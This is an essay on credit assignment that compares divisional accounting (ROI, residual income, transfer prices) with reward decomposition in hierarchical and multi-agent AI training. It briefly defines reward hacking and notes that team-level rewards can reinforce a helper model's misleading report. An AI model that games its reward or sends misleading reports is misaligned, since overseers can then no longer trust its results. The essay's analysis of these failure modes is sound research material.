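# How Organizations Misassign Credit to Their Units, and What It Shows About Dividing Reward in AI Systems

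## Why credit for a joint result is hard to divide

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a system contributed to a joint result. Companies face it when headquarters sets targets and bonuses for interdependent divisions, as do AI developers when they train a system in which one model assigns subtasks to others. In both cases, someone turns one result into several scores, which the parts then act on.

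The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in a settled case, *In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young* (2026), that managers at the US agricultural company raised the reported profit of its Nutrition segment in 2019, 2021 and 2022 by changing the prices of what Nutrition bought from sister segments. The changes lowered the sister segments' profits by the same amount.

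*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error in AI systems that research a question by sending parts of it to helper models. The main model may reach the right answer even when a helper returns a misleading report. If training gives every model the team's score, it rewards the misleading report.

A unit is any part of a larger system that somebody scores separately, such as a division, a helper model or a single search. The joint result is what the whole system achieves, such as company profit or a correct final answer. A local reward is the score, profit or bonus that one unit receives. Reward decomposition means splitting the reward for the joint result into local rewards. Credit misassignment occurs when a unit's local reward rises even though the unit has not helped the joint result, or fails to rise even though the unit has helped.

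### How a divisional company works

Accountants classify a division by what its manager answers for. The manager of a cost centre, such as a maintenance department, answers only for costs, and the manager of a revenue centre, usually a sales department, answers only for revenue. The manager of a profit centre answers for both, typically because the division runs a whole product line. The manager of an investment centre also answers for the capital the division uses.

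Masschelein's *Decentralisation and Transfer Pricing* gives the usual reasons for headquarters to delegate decisions to divisions: local managers know their customers and suppliers better, they react faster when they don't have to wait for instructions, and people with more responsibility tend to work harder and learn more. The drawback is that a division looks after its own performance and neglects its effect on the others. Masschelein's example is Microsoft, where the Office division was for a long time unwilling to adapt its software for touch and stylus.

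Once headquarters delegates work, it can no longer observe most of what it pays for. *Experimental Research in Managerial Accounting* (Sprinkle and Williamson, 2007) distinguishes two resulting problems. Moral hazard arises when owners cannot observe what employees do, such as how hard they work, and must judge them by imperfect proxies. Adverse selection arises when employees know something of value to the firm, such as what a job will cost, and use it for their own benefit. The standard response to both is to give each unit a performance number, which headquarters uses to set rewards and decide where to invest.

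When divisions of a company trade with each other, no sale to an outsider determines how much profit each one makes. Companies instead use a transfer price, the internal price that one division pays for what another supplies. It counts as revenue for the supplier and a cost for the buyer, so raising it moves profit from the buyer to the supplier. The company's total profit stays the same as long as neither division changes what it does.

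### How an AI agent system learns

A language model acting as an agent works in turns, each time reading what has happened so far and producing text. This text may be reasoning, an answer or a tool call (a request to run a search, a program or other software). The model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible next outputs, given what came before. In reinforcement learning, the trainer has the model attempt a task, scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and adjusts the model so that outputs from high-scoring attempts become more likely.

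An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward also depends on the steps along the way. Developers often prefer outcome rewards because a final answer is easier to check than a half-finished search.

The raw reward does not drive the adjustment directly. What matters is the advantage, which is how much better an attempt scored than some baseline. One common method, which Wu and colleagues use, samples several attempts at the same question and compares them with each other:

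advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model attempts a question four times and gets two right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Training makes everything in the right attempts more likely and everything in the wrong ones less likely. If all four attempts are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

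When every action in an attempt gets the same score, correct actions are penalized along with mistakes. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that one wrong tool call at the third turn draws the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Attempts are also getting long. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

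Credit is even harder to divide in teams of agents. An orchestrator is the model that divides the task and delegates its parts, and a subagent is a model instance that carries out one part and reports back. Zhang's survey of agent teams, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), describes Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the clearest public case of a trained orchestrator. Moonshot says the model can start up to 100 subagents and coordinate 1,500 steps. If all of them share one final reward, the signal that reaches any single decision becomes harder to tell from noise as the run grows. Zhang argues this informally and gives no rate, but it is easy to believe, because a reward that marks only the final result right or wrong provides one bit of information for all 1,500 steps.

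### When a local reward points the right way

Dividing credit is the same formal problem in a company and in a team of agents. Each unit *i* takes an action *a*ᵢ, and the joint result *G*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) depends on the actions of every unit. Unit *i* receives a local reward *r*ᵢ, which may also depend on what the others do. The decomposition into local rewards is aligned if, for every unit *i*, any change in *a*ᵢ alone that raises *r*ᵢ also raises *G*. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes this informally as the condition that "the overall system benefits" whenever the unit's own measure goes up.

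Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, use a stricter version. They call a system "factored" when a unit's change raises its own reward *if and only if* it raises *G*. A flat salary passes the weaker test because no action raises it, so nobody can increase their own pay by doing harm. It fails the stricter test because raising *G* doesn't increase their pay either, which makes it useless as an incentive. In an experiment that Sprinkle and Williamson review, people on a flat wage shirked when nobody could observe their effort.

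Masschelein uses a textbook example, Horizon Petroleum, whose rewards fail even the weaker test. Its refinery can buy crude oil on the Houston market at $85 a barrel, or it can ask the company's transportation division to buy from a supplier, Gulfmex, at $79 and ship the oil, which adds $1 of variable cost. The division also has fixed costs of $3 a barrel, and headquarters lets it charge full cost plus 5%, so the transfer price is 1.05 × (79 + 1 + 3) = $87.15. The company pays the fixed costs whichever oil the refinery picks, so a Gulfmex barrel costs the company $80.

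| Refinery's choice | Cost to the refinery | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Gulfmex, through the transportation division | $87.15 | $80.00 |
| Houston market | $85.00 | $85.00 |
| Effect of switching to Houston | saves $2.15 | loses $5.00 |

The refinery's manager costs the company $5 a barrel by doing what the profit measure rewards. Masschelein notes that the transportation division could still buy oil from Gulfmex and sell it in Houston itself, which would cancel the loss if the market were competitive enough. However, many internal products have no such market.

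The two divisions' profits in this example add up exactly to the company's, but Wolpert and Tumer use a traffic problem to show that this does not stop individual choices from harming the whole. Six drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch that delays each driver by 10*x* when *x* drivers use it, and a wide stretch that delays each by 50 + *x*. With three drivers on each route, everyone's delay is 30 + 53 = 83. Then a link road is built that joins the two narrow stretches and bypasses the wide ones, with a delay of 10 + *x* per driver. The first driver to switch has a delay of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 and saves 2, while the total for all six rises from 498 to 524. Drivers keep switching as long as it shortens their own delay, until two are on each of the three possible routes and all six have a delay of 92. The individual delays sum to the total at every stage,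 yet each switch that helps the driver who makes it increases the total.

An easy way to guarantee alignment is to give every unit the whole joint result as its reward, so that *r*ᵢ = *G* and whatever raises one raises the other. Wolpert and Tumer object that in a large system a unit can hardly detect its own effect on a total that depends on every unit, so it may never learn what to do. This is the dilution that Zhang describes in agent teams. A good local reward must therefore be both aligned and sensitive to what its own unit does, and much of the work in the field goes into designing rewards that meet both requirements.

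Alignment is defined only for changes by one unit at a time, so it guarantees nothing when two units change together. A team can settle on a poor arrangement that no single member can improve, even though two members could improve it together.

### Guiding decisions and measuring contribution

A local reward has two uses with different requirements. It guides a unit's decisions by rewarding some actions more than others, and it gives an overseer a measure of the unit's contribution.

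Guiding a unit and measuring its contribution are mathematically different. Guidance depends only on how *r*ᵢ changes as unit *i* changes its own actions. Adding a constant to *r*ᵢ, such as a million dollars a year, leaves every comparison between actions the same, but it makes an otherwise accurate measure of the unit's contribution wrong by a million dollars a year.

Accounting researchers have long made a similar distinction. Sprinkle and Williamson, using terms from a 1976 paper by Demski and Feltham, distinguish two roles of accounting information. Its "decision-facilitating" role is to help people plan and choose, and its "decision-influencing" role is to motivate them through monitoring, evaluation and reward. Sprinkle and Williamson add that the two roles are often not independent. Narayanan and Davila (1998), in *Using delegation and control systems to mitigate the trade-off*, treat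 the tension between them as a trade-off between using a signal to evaluate performance and using it to learn.

Horizon Petroleum illustrates the conflict. Suppose headquarters drops the full-cost rule and sets the transfer price at the variable cost of $80. The refinery then buys from Gulfmex, as the company wants. But the transportation division receives $80 for a barrel that costs it $83 with fixed costs included, so it records a loss of $3 per barrel, however well its people work. Stanford GSB (2004) quotes the accounting scholar Stefan Reichelstein on the first use of transfer prices, which is to show managers "what the value or price of some intermediate product is". The $80 price does this well, but it also makes a useful division look like one that should be closed.

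AI developers also use credit in both ways. In training, credit is guidance. The advantage has to push the policy in the right direction, but it doesn't have to measure a subagent's worth. Choosing which subagents to keep does require measurement. *BOAD* (2025), a method for assembling teams of software-engineering agents, has to score each candidate subagent, and the simple score is the success rate of the runs in which the subagent took part. A weak subagent that often works alongside strong ones then gets a high score despite contributing little, which is known as the free-rider problem.

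A deeper difficulty with measurement is that a unit's contribution may not have a single value. Suppose a product earns $10 million but would earn nothing if either the design division or the factory were missing. Removing either one would lose the company $10 million, so by this measure their contributions total $20 million, twice what there is to divide. If the joint result were simply a sum of separate parts, each unit could take its own part without dispute, but companies and agent teams exist largely because their results are not simple sums.

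Records of past performance don't settle the matter either, because they show what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. Zhang's survey of credit assignment includes a short proof that a log can be insufficient to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. If a hidden circumstance always dictates the action and every run succeeds, the log never shows the action under the other circumstance, so it is equally consistent with the action raising the chance of success and with the action lowering it. A developer can sometimes solve this problem by restoring the system to the same state and trying a different action, but a headquarters cannot rerun last year without one of its divisions.

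### Five views and four questions

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave the problem its name in 1961, asking how to share the credit for a won game among the vast number of decisions behind it. Five main views on how to do so have counterparts in companies and in AI:

- Each unit should answer for its own results, such as a division's profit on the assets it uses or a subagent's success at its own subtask.
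- Units should pay each other for what they use, so that a unit's profit reflects what it takes from the others and what it supplies to them.
- Credit should follow activities, as in activity-based costing, which assigns overhead to products by the work they cause, and in process rewards for single steps of an AI agent's run.
- Each unit should earn its marginal contribution, either the joint result minus what it would have been without the unit (the difference reward) or an average of the unit's contribution over every order in which the units could have joined (the Shapley value).
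- Only the joint result should earn a reward, and an informed judge, human or machine, should assess the parts.

Supporters of these views disagree on four questions. The first is whether finer measurement makes credit more accurate or only adds more numbers that could be wrong. The second is whether units distort a measure once their reward depends on it. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward by means that do not serve its purpose. The third is whether dividing the reward produces better joint results than sharing it. The fourth is which lessons from companies apply to trained components, since a division manager has a career, a salary and private knowledge to protect, whereas the orchestrator and subagents in the system that Wu and colleagues train are the same model under different instructions.

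## The view that each unit should answer for its own results

The most direct way to divide credit is to score each unit on its own results. The chemicals company DuPont and then General Motors (GM) built their management around this idea in the 1910s and 1920s. AI researchers reached a similar arrangement in the 1990s, when they began training systems in which one level sets tasks for another.

### Return on investment at DuPont and General Motors

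As DuPont branched out from explosives into lacquers, plastics and dyes, its executives had no common yardstick for the different businesses. Hagley's *The Father of ROI* (2015) recounts how Donaldson Brown, an assistant treasurer with no formal training in finance, supplied one in 1914. Return on investment (ROI) is a division's profit divided by the assets it uses. Brown's version splits it into two factors:

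ROI = (profit / sales) × (sales / assets)

Suppose a division has annual sales of 200, a profit of 20 and assets of 100. Its margin is 10% and it turns its assets over twice a year, so its ROI is 20%. The manager can raise ROI to 25% by cutting costs by 5, or by making the same sales and profit with assets of 80. DuPont soon made ROI the main measure for all its operating departments and required an ROI forecast with every request for capital. Brown took the method to GM in 1921.

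Alfred Sloan, who ran GM, explained the appeal of judging each division by its own results in a memoir, part of which appears with a commentary in Sloan and Sawers's *How Sloan built cars and value at General Motors* (1999). Sloan wanted to leave divisions alone without losing control of them, and argued that this was safe if headquarters had "the means to review and judge the effectiveness of operations". Each division manager sent in monthly results, which the central finance office put on a standard form. For some years the form also showed the division's rank by return on investment. Executives discussed poor results with the managers concerned, though Sloan insisted that the figures gave no automatic answers. According to the historian Alfred Chandler, whose work American Heritage describes, no management expert in 1920 would have recommended independent divisions under central coordination,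 because no organization had tried it.

*Management Accounting in an Early Multidivisional Organization* (Johnson, 1978) gives another argument for judging each division by its own profit. In a company organized by function, with separate departments for manufacturing and sales, top managers can't easily tell how much each department adds to company profit, and they tend to tolerate some overstaffing and waste in exchange for smooth cooperation. Waste is harder to hide in a division that has its own profit figure.

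GM is the most famous example of measuring divisions separately, but it also gave its managers an incentive to serve the whole company. Johnson quotes Sloan's remark that the company's bonus plan "established the concept of corporate profit in place of divisional profits".

### How ROI misleads a division

A project is worth doing if it earns more than the cost of capital, the return the company's investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. ROI applies a different test, and residual income, which is a division's profit minus a charge for the capital it uses, shows when the two tests lead to different decisions. The table uses a cost of capital of 12%.

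| | Assets | Profit | ROI | Residual income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong division | 100 | 25 | 25.0% | 13 |
| Strong division with a project earning 9 on 50 | 150 | 34 | 22.7% | 16 |
| Weak division | 100 | 8 | 8.0% | −4 |
| Weak division with a project earning 5 on 50 | 150 | 13 | 8.7% | −5 |

The strong division's project earns 18%, well above the cost of capital, but a manager judged on ROI rejects it because it would lower the division's average ROI. The weak division's project earns only 10%, below the cost of capital, but its manager accepts it because it would raise that division's average.

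A project raises ROI whenever it earns more than the division already earns, so managers make the wrong choice on every project whose return lies between the division's current ROI and the cost of capital. A more successful division therefore turns down more good projects. It may also sell good assets. If the strong division sells equipment worth 20 that earns 3 a year, a 15% return, its ROI rises from 25% to 27.5%.

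Brown understood that the correct test is whether each increase in volume earns at least the cost of the extra capital it needs, as he wrote in a 1924 article that Sloan quotes. The commentary in Sloan and Sawers identifies GM's ranking of divisions by ROI as the system's one flaw, because it drew attention to the average return. Johnson treats the claim that GM's system discouraged sound projects as an allegation, and the arithmetic can't show how many projects the divisions turned down.

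### Residual income and the timing of costs

Paying managers for residual income removes this error:

residual income = profit − (cost of capital × assets)

A project now improves the score whenever it earns more than the cost of capital, regardless of how the division was doing before. *Evidence on EVA®* (Biddle, Bowen and Wallace, 1999) traces the idea to the 1770s and the name to General Electric in the 1950s. The best-known version is Economic Value Added (EVA), a trademark of the consulting firm Stern Stewart. EVA adjusts the accounts before charging for capital, for example by treating research spending as an investment to write off over several years instead of an immediate cost. Stern Stewart has devised more than 160 adjustments, but most clients use only a few.

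Over a project's whole life, residual income gives the right answer, because its total, discounted to the present, equals the project's net present value (NPV), the present value of the cash it brings in minus what it costs. But a manager may not wait that long. Suppose the cost of capital is 10% and a machine costs 210, brings in 125 at the end of each of two years and is then worthless. Its NPV is about 6.9, so the company should buy it. The table compares straight-line depreciation, which writes off the same amount each year, with an alternative rule.

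| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash received | 125 | 125 |
| Straight-line depreciation | 105 | 105 |
| Capital charge | 21 | 10.5 |
| **Residual income, straight-line** | **−1** | **9.5** |
| Depreciation under the alternative rule | 100 | 110 |
| Capital charge | 21 | 11 |
| **Residual income, alternative rule** | **4** | **4** |

With straight-line depreciation, the capital charge is largest at the start, when the machine's book value is highest. The project shows a loss in its first year, and a manager who expects to change jobs soon will reject it. The problem is worse when the benefits arrive late. Biddle and colleagues report that Boeing uses a measure based on forecast cash flows because the work of winning a large aircraft order may not affect sales or earnings for five or ten years.

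Rogerson (1997), in *Intertemporal Cost Allocation and Managerial Investment Incentives*, and Reichelstein (1997), in *Investment Decisions and Managerial Performance Evaluation*, developed the alternative rule. It spreads the cost of an investment in proportion to the cash that the investment brings in each year. Suppose a project costs *b* and pays *x*ₜ*y* in year *t*. Headquarters knows the pattern over time, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, but only the manager knows the project's profitability, *y*. Let *X* be the sum of the *x*ₜ, each discounted to the present. The rule sets the total charge for year *t*, depreciation and capital charge together, at *bx*ₜ/*X*. Then:

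residual income in year *t* = *x*ₜ*y* − *bx*ₜ/*X* = *x*ₜ(*yX* − *b*)/*X* = *x*ₜ × NPV / *X*

A good project therefore raises the score every year and a bad one lowers it every year, so it doesn't matter how long the manager plans to stay. An earlier version, *Inter-temporal Cost Allocation and Managerial Investment Incentives* (Rogerson, 1993), proves that only one allocation rule works for every manager's time preferences and every pay scheme in which higher income never lowers pay. It also shows that managers invest too little when companies write off intangible investments at once, as they commonly do.

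The rule requires headquarters to know the pattern of returns in advance, and Dutta and Reichelstein (2000), in *Controlling Investment Decisions*, point out that the original proofs do not account for managers hiding how hard they work. A manager with an unusually profitable project can work less and still reach the expected results. Dutta and Reichelstein find that residual income with the same depreciation rule is still the best measure, but that the capital charge must be higher than the company's true cost of capital. The company then gives up some slightly profitable projects to avoid overpaying managers for what they know. If several divisions compete for limited funds, the charge must rise again, to a level that depends on the returns the other divisions could earn, so a division's score no longer depends only on its own results.

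Even a perfect depreciation rule corrects only errors of timing. It doesn't account for a project's effects on other divisions, so Horizon Petroleum's refinery would still have bought the wrong oil.

### What companies did after adopting residual income

Wallace (1997), in *Adopting residual income-based compensation plans*, tested whether managers respond to a capital charge. Wallace compared 40 companies that began to use residual income in their pay plans with 40 similar companies that kept traditional plans, covering five years before the change and three years after it. Biddle and colleagues, who include Wallace, report these average changes relative to the comparison companies:

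| Measure | Relative change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Sales per dollar of assets | +14% |
| Sales of assets | +100% |
| New investment | −21% |
| Share repurchases per share | +112% |
| Residual income | nearly +$190 million a year |

One would expect these changes from managers who suddenly had to pay for capital. Biddle and colleagues also describe a manufacturer whose purchasing department had reason to seek low prices from suppliers but little reason to keep stocks low. After adopting EVA, the company moved many of its purchases to wholesalers, reportedly accepting prices up to 15% higher to hold fewer parts.

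It is less clear whether the changes made shareholders richer. Managers who cut investment may have dropped bad projects, good ones or both. The companies also chose their own pay plans, perhaps when their managers already expected good years, and may have reorganized at the same time. Wallace compared whole companies, so the study is evidence that people respond to a capital charge but is of little help in deciding how to divide credit between divisions.

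Later work supports only part of the result. *The Long-Term Effect of Economic Value Added Adoption* uses data from 1981 to 2012 on 89 EVA adopters and compares each one directly with its own matched company, which Wallace's statistical model did not do. It confirms the fall in new investment but finds no change in asset sales. It also finds that adopters used their assets less intensively and paid out less to shareholders, the opposite of Wallace's findings.

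Part of the disagreement may come from how the companies paid managers before they adopted residual income. A manager paid on earnings gets capital almost free and may invest too much, whereas a successful manager paid on ROI invests too little. Moving to residual income should therefore reduce investment in the first group and raise it in the second. Balachandran compared the two groups in *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?* (2006) and found opposite patterns, although the changes within each group were weaker and mixed.

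Biddle and colleagues also provide evidence that a measure can be a useful incentive without being informative to investors. Across 6,174 company-years, ordinary earnings explained 13% of the variation in annual stock returns, compared with 7% for residual income and 6% for EVA. Investors learned less from residual income and EVA than from earnings, but this doesn't show that those two measures were worse at guiding managers.

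### Should managers answer only for what they control?

Under residual income, managers are still responsible for anything that affects the division's profit, including bad weather and bills from headquarters. Under the controllability principle, managers should answer only for what they can control. *Divisional performance management*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, suggests specifying which budget lines count as controllable, and distinguishes between judging a division and judging its manager. Suppose a division earns 30 before its share of head-office costs, which is 10. The manager is judged on the 30 because he or she can't reduce the head-office bill. The division is judged on the remaining 20, which shows whether it covers its share of the company's costs.

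David Solomons proposed residual income as a way to make both judgements separately. *Dynamic Performance Measurement* (Dutta, 2007) calls his 1965 book on divisional performance pioneering. GM had followed something like the controllability principle decades earlier. Johnson notes that GM kept income taxes and corporate expenses out of the divisions' accounts.

The principle seems fair, and it spares managers the risk of losing pay through bad luck. But the economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that it can throw away useful information. In Holmström's model, an owner can't observe a manager's effort, *a*, and pays according to a result, *x*, that depends on both effort and luck. The owner should also use another piece of information, *y*, if it helps to infer effort from the result. The exception is when the joint probability of *x* and *y* can take the form

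*f*(*x*, *y* | *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*)

Here effort appears only alongside *x*, so anyone who knows *x* learns nothing more about effort from *y*. This is the informativeness principle, and it doesn't require the manager to control *y*.

For example, suppose two divisions sell farm supplies in the same region. Weather moves their profits up or down together, with a standard deviation of 10, and each division also has independent luck with a standard deviation of 3. If the first manager's effort is judged by the first division's profit alone, the noise has a standard deviation of √(100 + 9) ≈ 10.4. Subtracting the second division's profit removes the effect of weather and reduces the standard deviation to √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.2. The first manager has no control over the second division's profit, but including it makes the assessment much more precise.

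Rick Antle and Joel Demski applied this reasoning to divisional accounting in 1988. In their analysis, a figure should count in judging a manager if the manager's actions affect it once headquarters has allowed for everything else it knows. A factory manager can raise revenue by producing more. But if headquarters already knows how many units the factory made, and the manager has no effect on the price, revenue adds only the effect of market luck. The ordinary controllability principle would wrongly include revenue and wrongly exclude the neighbouring division's profit.

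Holmström's result is the better guide to what a score can show about effort, but his model has only one manager. When there are two, subtracting the other's profit from each manager's score gives each a reason to harm the other. If a division can raise its score by withholding parts or customer information from its neighbour, its reward is no longer aligned. Comparisons are therefore safest between units that are affected by the same luck but can't affect each other.

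### Rewarding a worker for following a mistaken order

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) applies a strict form of controllability to machine learning. Its system has several levels of learning programs, called managers and sub-managers. Each manager sets a task for the level below and rewards it, and only the lowest level acts in the world. Under a rule called "reward hiding", a sub-manager is rewarded for completing its task even if the task was a mistake. It gets no reward if it fails at the task but happens to achieve what the manager needed.

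Suppose an orchestrator needs the founding year of one company but asks a subagent about another company with a similar name. Under reward hiding, the subagent earns its reward by reporting the year for the company in the request, and the orchestrator loses reward for the error. This is credit misassignment, but Dayan and Hinton accept it because it lets the lower levels learn useful skills before the whole system has ever succeeded. They also protect managers from their subordinates' errors by having a manager update its estimate of an order's value only when the levels below carried the order out.

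Dayan and Hinton tested the system in a maze, which they divided into quarters, then quarters of quarters, with a manager for each region. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search of the current one. On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the system at first learned more slowly than a standard single-level learner, because many low-level moves did not carry out the managers' orders. Later it learned much faster. It also adapted well when the goal moved, since it had already learned how to get around. They warn that they made little effort to tune either learner, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

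The divisions also caused mistakes. At one square the trained system preferred to go north when south was better, which Dayan and Hinton attribute to how they had split up the maze. A sub-manager must also learn to carry out every order its manager could give, including useless ones.

### The room with two doors

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, studies exactly this kind of mistake. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks, and the system learns a policy for each. It splits the value of starting a subtask into two parts:

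*Q*(*i*, *s*, *a*) = *V*(*a*, *s*) + *C*(*i*, *s*, *a*)

Here *V* is the reward the system expects while it carries out subtask *a* from situation *s*, and *C* is the reward it expects afterwards while finishing the larger task *i*. In Dietterich's example, a taxi loses 1 point for each action and gains 20 for delivering its passenger. It needs one move to reach the passenger, one action to pick them up, seven moves to the destination and one action to let them out, so the total is 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ divides this into −1 for the first move, −1 for the pickup and +12 for everything after it. The parts add up exactly to the total, as divisional profits do, but this again doesn't guarantee the right choices within each subtask.

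Dietterich defines two standards for such a system. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of any policy that the division into subtasks allows. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask alone, given the policies of the subtasks below it. MAXQ is designed to learn a recursively optimal policy.

The difference appears in a simple maze. A robot in the left-hand room must reach a goal in the right-hand room, and it loses 1 point for each move. The left-hand room has two doors. The goal is 2 steps from the upper door and 6 steps from the lower one. The two subtasks are leaving the room and reaching the goal. Suppose the robot starts 2 steps from the lower door and 4 steps from the upper one.

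| Door | Steps to leave the room | Steps from door to goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Upper | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The subtask of leaving the room ends when the robot reaches a door, so its best policy is to use the lower door. This saves 2 steps on the subtask but adds 2 to the whole journey. The result is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. More training won't help, because the robot has already learned the policy that maximizes its local reward.

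The loss can be much larger. *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning* (Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes, 2008) describes a version in which a vehicle will need fuel later, but the subtask of leaving the room doesn't account for it. Under the recursively optimal policy, the vehicle leaves without refuelling and scores −50, while under the hierarchically optimal policy it refuels first and scores 3. Schultink and colleagues fix this with payments between subtasks.

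Dietterich shows that the programmer can also fix this by adding the right reward at each exit. If the reward is −2 for leaving by the upper door and −6 for leaving by the lower door, the totals are −6 and −8, so the subtask's policy takes the upper door. The exit rewards are the costs of the rest of the journey, so the programmer must already know, or guess, what happens outside the subtask. Residual income also requires outside information, because the capital charge depends on what the money could earn elsewhere, which the division can't work out from its own accounts.

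An algorithm by Dean and Lin (1995) starts from guessed exit values and improves them by repeatedly solving the whole problem. It eventually finds the hierarchically optimal policy, but Dietterich notes that it isn't always faster than solving the problem without subtasks. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains an option that takes less computation. When *MAXQ* programmers know which outside facts matter to a subtask, they can give it those facts, such as the final destination, so that it chooses its exit accordingly.

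Dietterich accepts the weaker standard because a subtask that ignores its surroundings can be learned once and used in many places, whereas one that depends on the rest of the journey may need relearning whenever the journey changes. Independent divisions appeal largely for the same reason. But even simple subtasks must be defined carefully. Dietterich describes a robot that can also move west and whose second subtask ends when it reaches the goal *or* leaves the right-hand room. From most squares, the quickest way to end the subtask is to go back through a door, so the robot moves between the two rooms forever.

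### Training workers on the manager's advantage

A more recent system drops the rule that a worker should be rewarded for following an order even when the order is bad. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) trains teams of simulated agents with a method called HiMPo. As in the feudal system, upper levels set goals for lower ones. But a worker's reward is the advantage of the goal it received, which measures how much better the goal turned out than the upper level expected. If a goal lasts five steps and turns out 10 points better than expected, each of the worker's five actions earns 2 points. If the goal was a mistake, the worker can carry it out perfectly and still receive a negative reward.

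This breaks the controllability principle, since workers don't choose their goals, but it connects each worker's reward to the wider task. Marzi and colleagues prove that improving the reward at any one level also improves the overall objective. Their proofs assume that the other levels stay fixed, that future rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, and that goals don't last too long. In the experiments they train all the levels at once, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

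In one experiment, ten agents gather resources on a grid. An agent can consume a resource for its own reward or deliver it to a fixed place, which extends the game for everyone. Every method did well on the easy version. On the hard version, the three comparison methods learned to pursue individual rewards, while HiMPo's agents learned to cooperate and earned more. But the comparison methods had no managers, so this result doesn't show whether the reward rule or the hierarchy caused the improvement.

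A second experiment, in which robots explore an area together, tests the reward rule more directly. Giving workers the reward from the environment as well as the manager's advantage slowed their learning and did not improve their final performance. But the sub-managers, at the middle level, did need to be scored partly on the workers' environmental rewards. When Marzi and colleagues scored them only on the advantage from above, performance was poor.

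## The view that units should pay each other for what they use

A division that answers only for its own profit has no reason to care what its choices cost other divisions. Transfer prices are meant to give it a reason, by charging it for what it takes and paying it for what it supplies. Supporters of this view argue that, with the right prices, each manager can pursue the division's own profit and still serve the whole company, without headquarters planning every shipment. Eden (2019), in *The Economics of Transfer Pricing*, reports that trade between units of the same group, which uses these prices, made up 42.2% of US trade in goods in 2016.

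### Hirshleifer's two rules

In *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing*, Hirshleifer (1956) worked out what units of a company should charge each other, and textbooks adopted the answer. If the product has a competitive outside market, the transfer price should equal the market price. Otherwise it should equal the supplier's marginal cost, the cost of making one more item. Under both rules, the buyer pays what the company gives up by supplying the item.

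Suppose a company's factory makes a component at a constant marginal cost of 40. Its sales division spends another 20 turning each component into a finished product, and can sell *q* units at a price of 200 − *q* each. Nobody outside the company buys or sells the component. The company's profit is *q*(200 − *q* − 60) = *q*(140 − *q*), which reaches its maximum of 4,900 at 70 units.

If the sales division pays a transfer price *t* for each component, its own profit is *q*(180 − *t* − *q*), which is highest when *q* is (180 − *t*)/2. It chooses 70 units only if *t* is 40, the factory's marginal cost.

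| Transfer price | Units sold | Factory's profit | Sales division's profit | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (marginal cost) | 70 | 0 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| 80 | 50 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 4,500 |
| 110 (the factory's own best price) | 35 | 2,450 | 1,225 | 3,675 |

At any price above 40, the sales division treats the factory's margin as a cost and sells too few units. Economists call this double marginalization, because each division adds its own margin to the price. If the factory sets the price to suit itself, it raises the price from 40 to 110. This misassigns credit, because the factory's profit rises by 2,450 while the company's falls by 1,225.

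As at Horizon Petroleum, however, the price that leads to the best decisions is the least accurate measure of contribution. At a price of 40, the factory gets no credit, although the company would lose the whole 4,900 without the factory.

A competitive outside market removes this conflict. Suppose the factory can make at most 100 components and outsiders will buy any number at 80. Each component the sales division uses is one the company can't sell outside for 80, so 80 is the right transfer price. At that price the sales division takes 50, outsiders buy the other 50, and the company earns 6,500. At a transfer price of 40, the sales division would take 70 and the company would earn only 6,100. The price of 80 also gives the factory a sensible score of 4,000, which is what it would earn as an independent business.

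Baldenius and Reichelstein (2006) find that nearly all researchers agree that market prices are right under these conditions. But the conditions are rare inside companies. Eden notes that the rule fails when the outside market is thin or missing, or when the divisions' costs or sales depend on each other, and that such dependence is normal in multinational companies. Spare capacity also affects the right price. If outsiders wanted only 20 components, the factory could serve everyone, and the right price for the sales division would go back to 40.

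Taxes give companies another reason to adjust the transfer price. Stanford GSB's *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* gives the example of Ford, which might put a low price on engines it builds in Germany and ships to Mexico, because Germany taxes profits more heavily. The German managers might then feel cheated about their bonuses.

### Searching for the right prices

Baldenius (2008), in *Internal Pricing*, considers Hirshleifer's result of limited practical value because headquarters typically doesn't know the marginal cost of individual products, and so can't charge it. Setting the price is even harder if marginal cost rises with output, because the right price then depends on demand as well. Headquarters would have to solve the whole production problem to find the price, which was meant to make solving it unnecessary.

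In the 1930s, economists debated the same difficulty for whole countries. Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not plan production rationally because it would have no markets to set prices. Fred Taylor and Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could announce prices, see which goods ran short or piled up, and adjust the prices. In *Systems Analysis by Multilevel Methods*, Dirickx and Jennergren (1979) count this debate among the inspirations for mathematical planning methods that pass prices and plans between headquarters and divisions.

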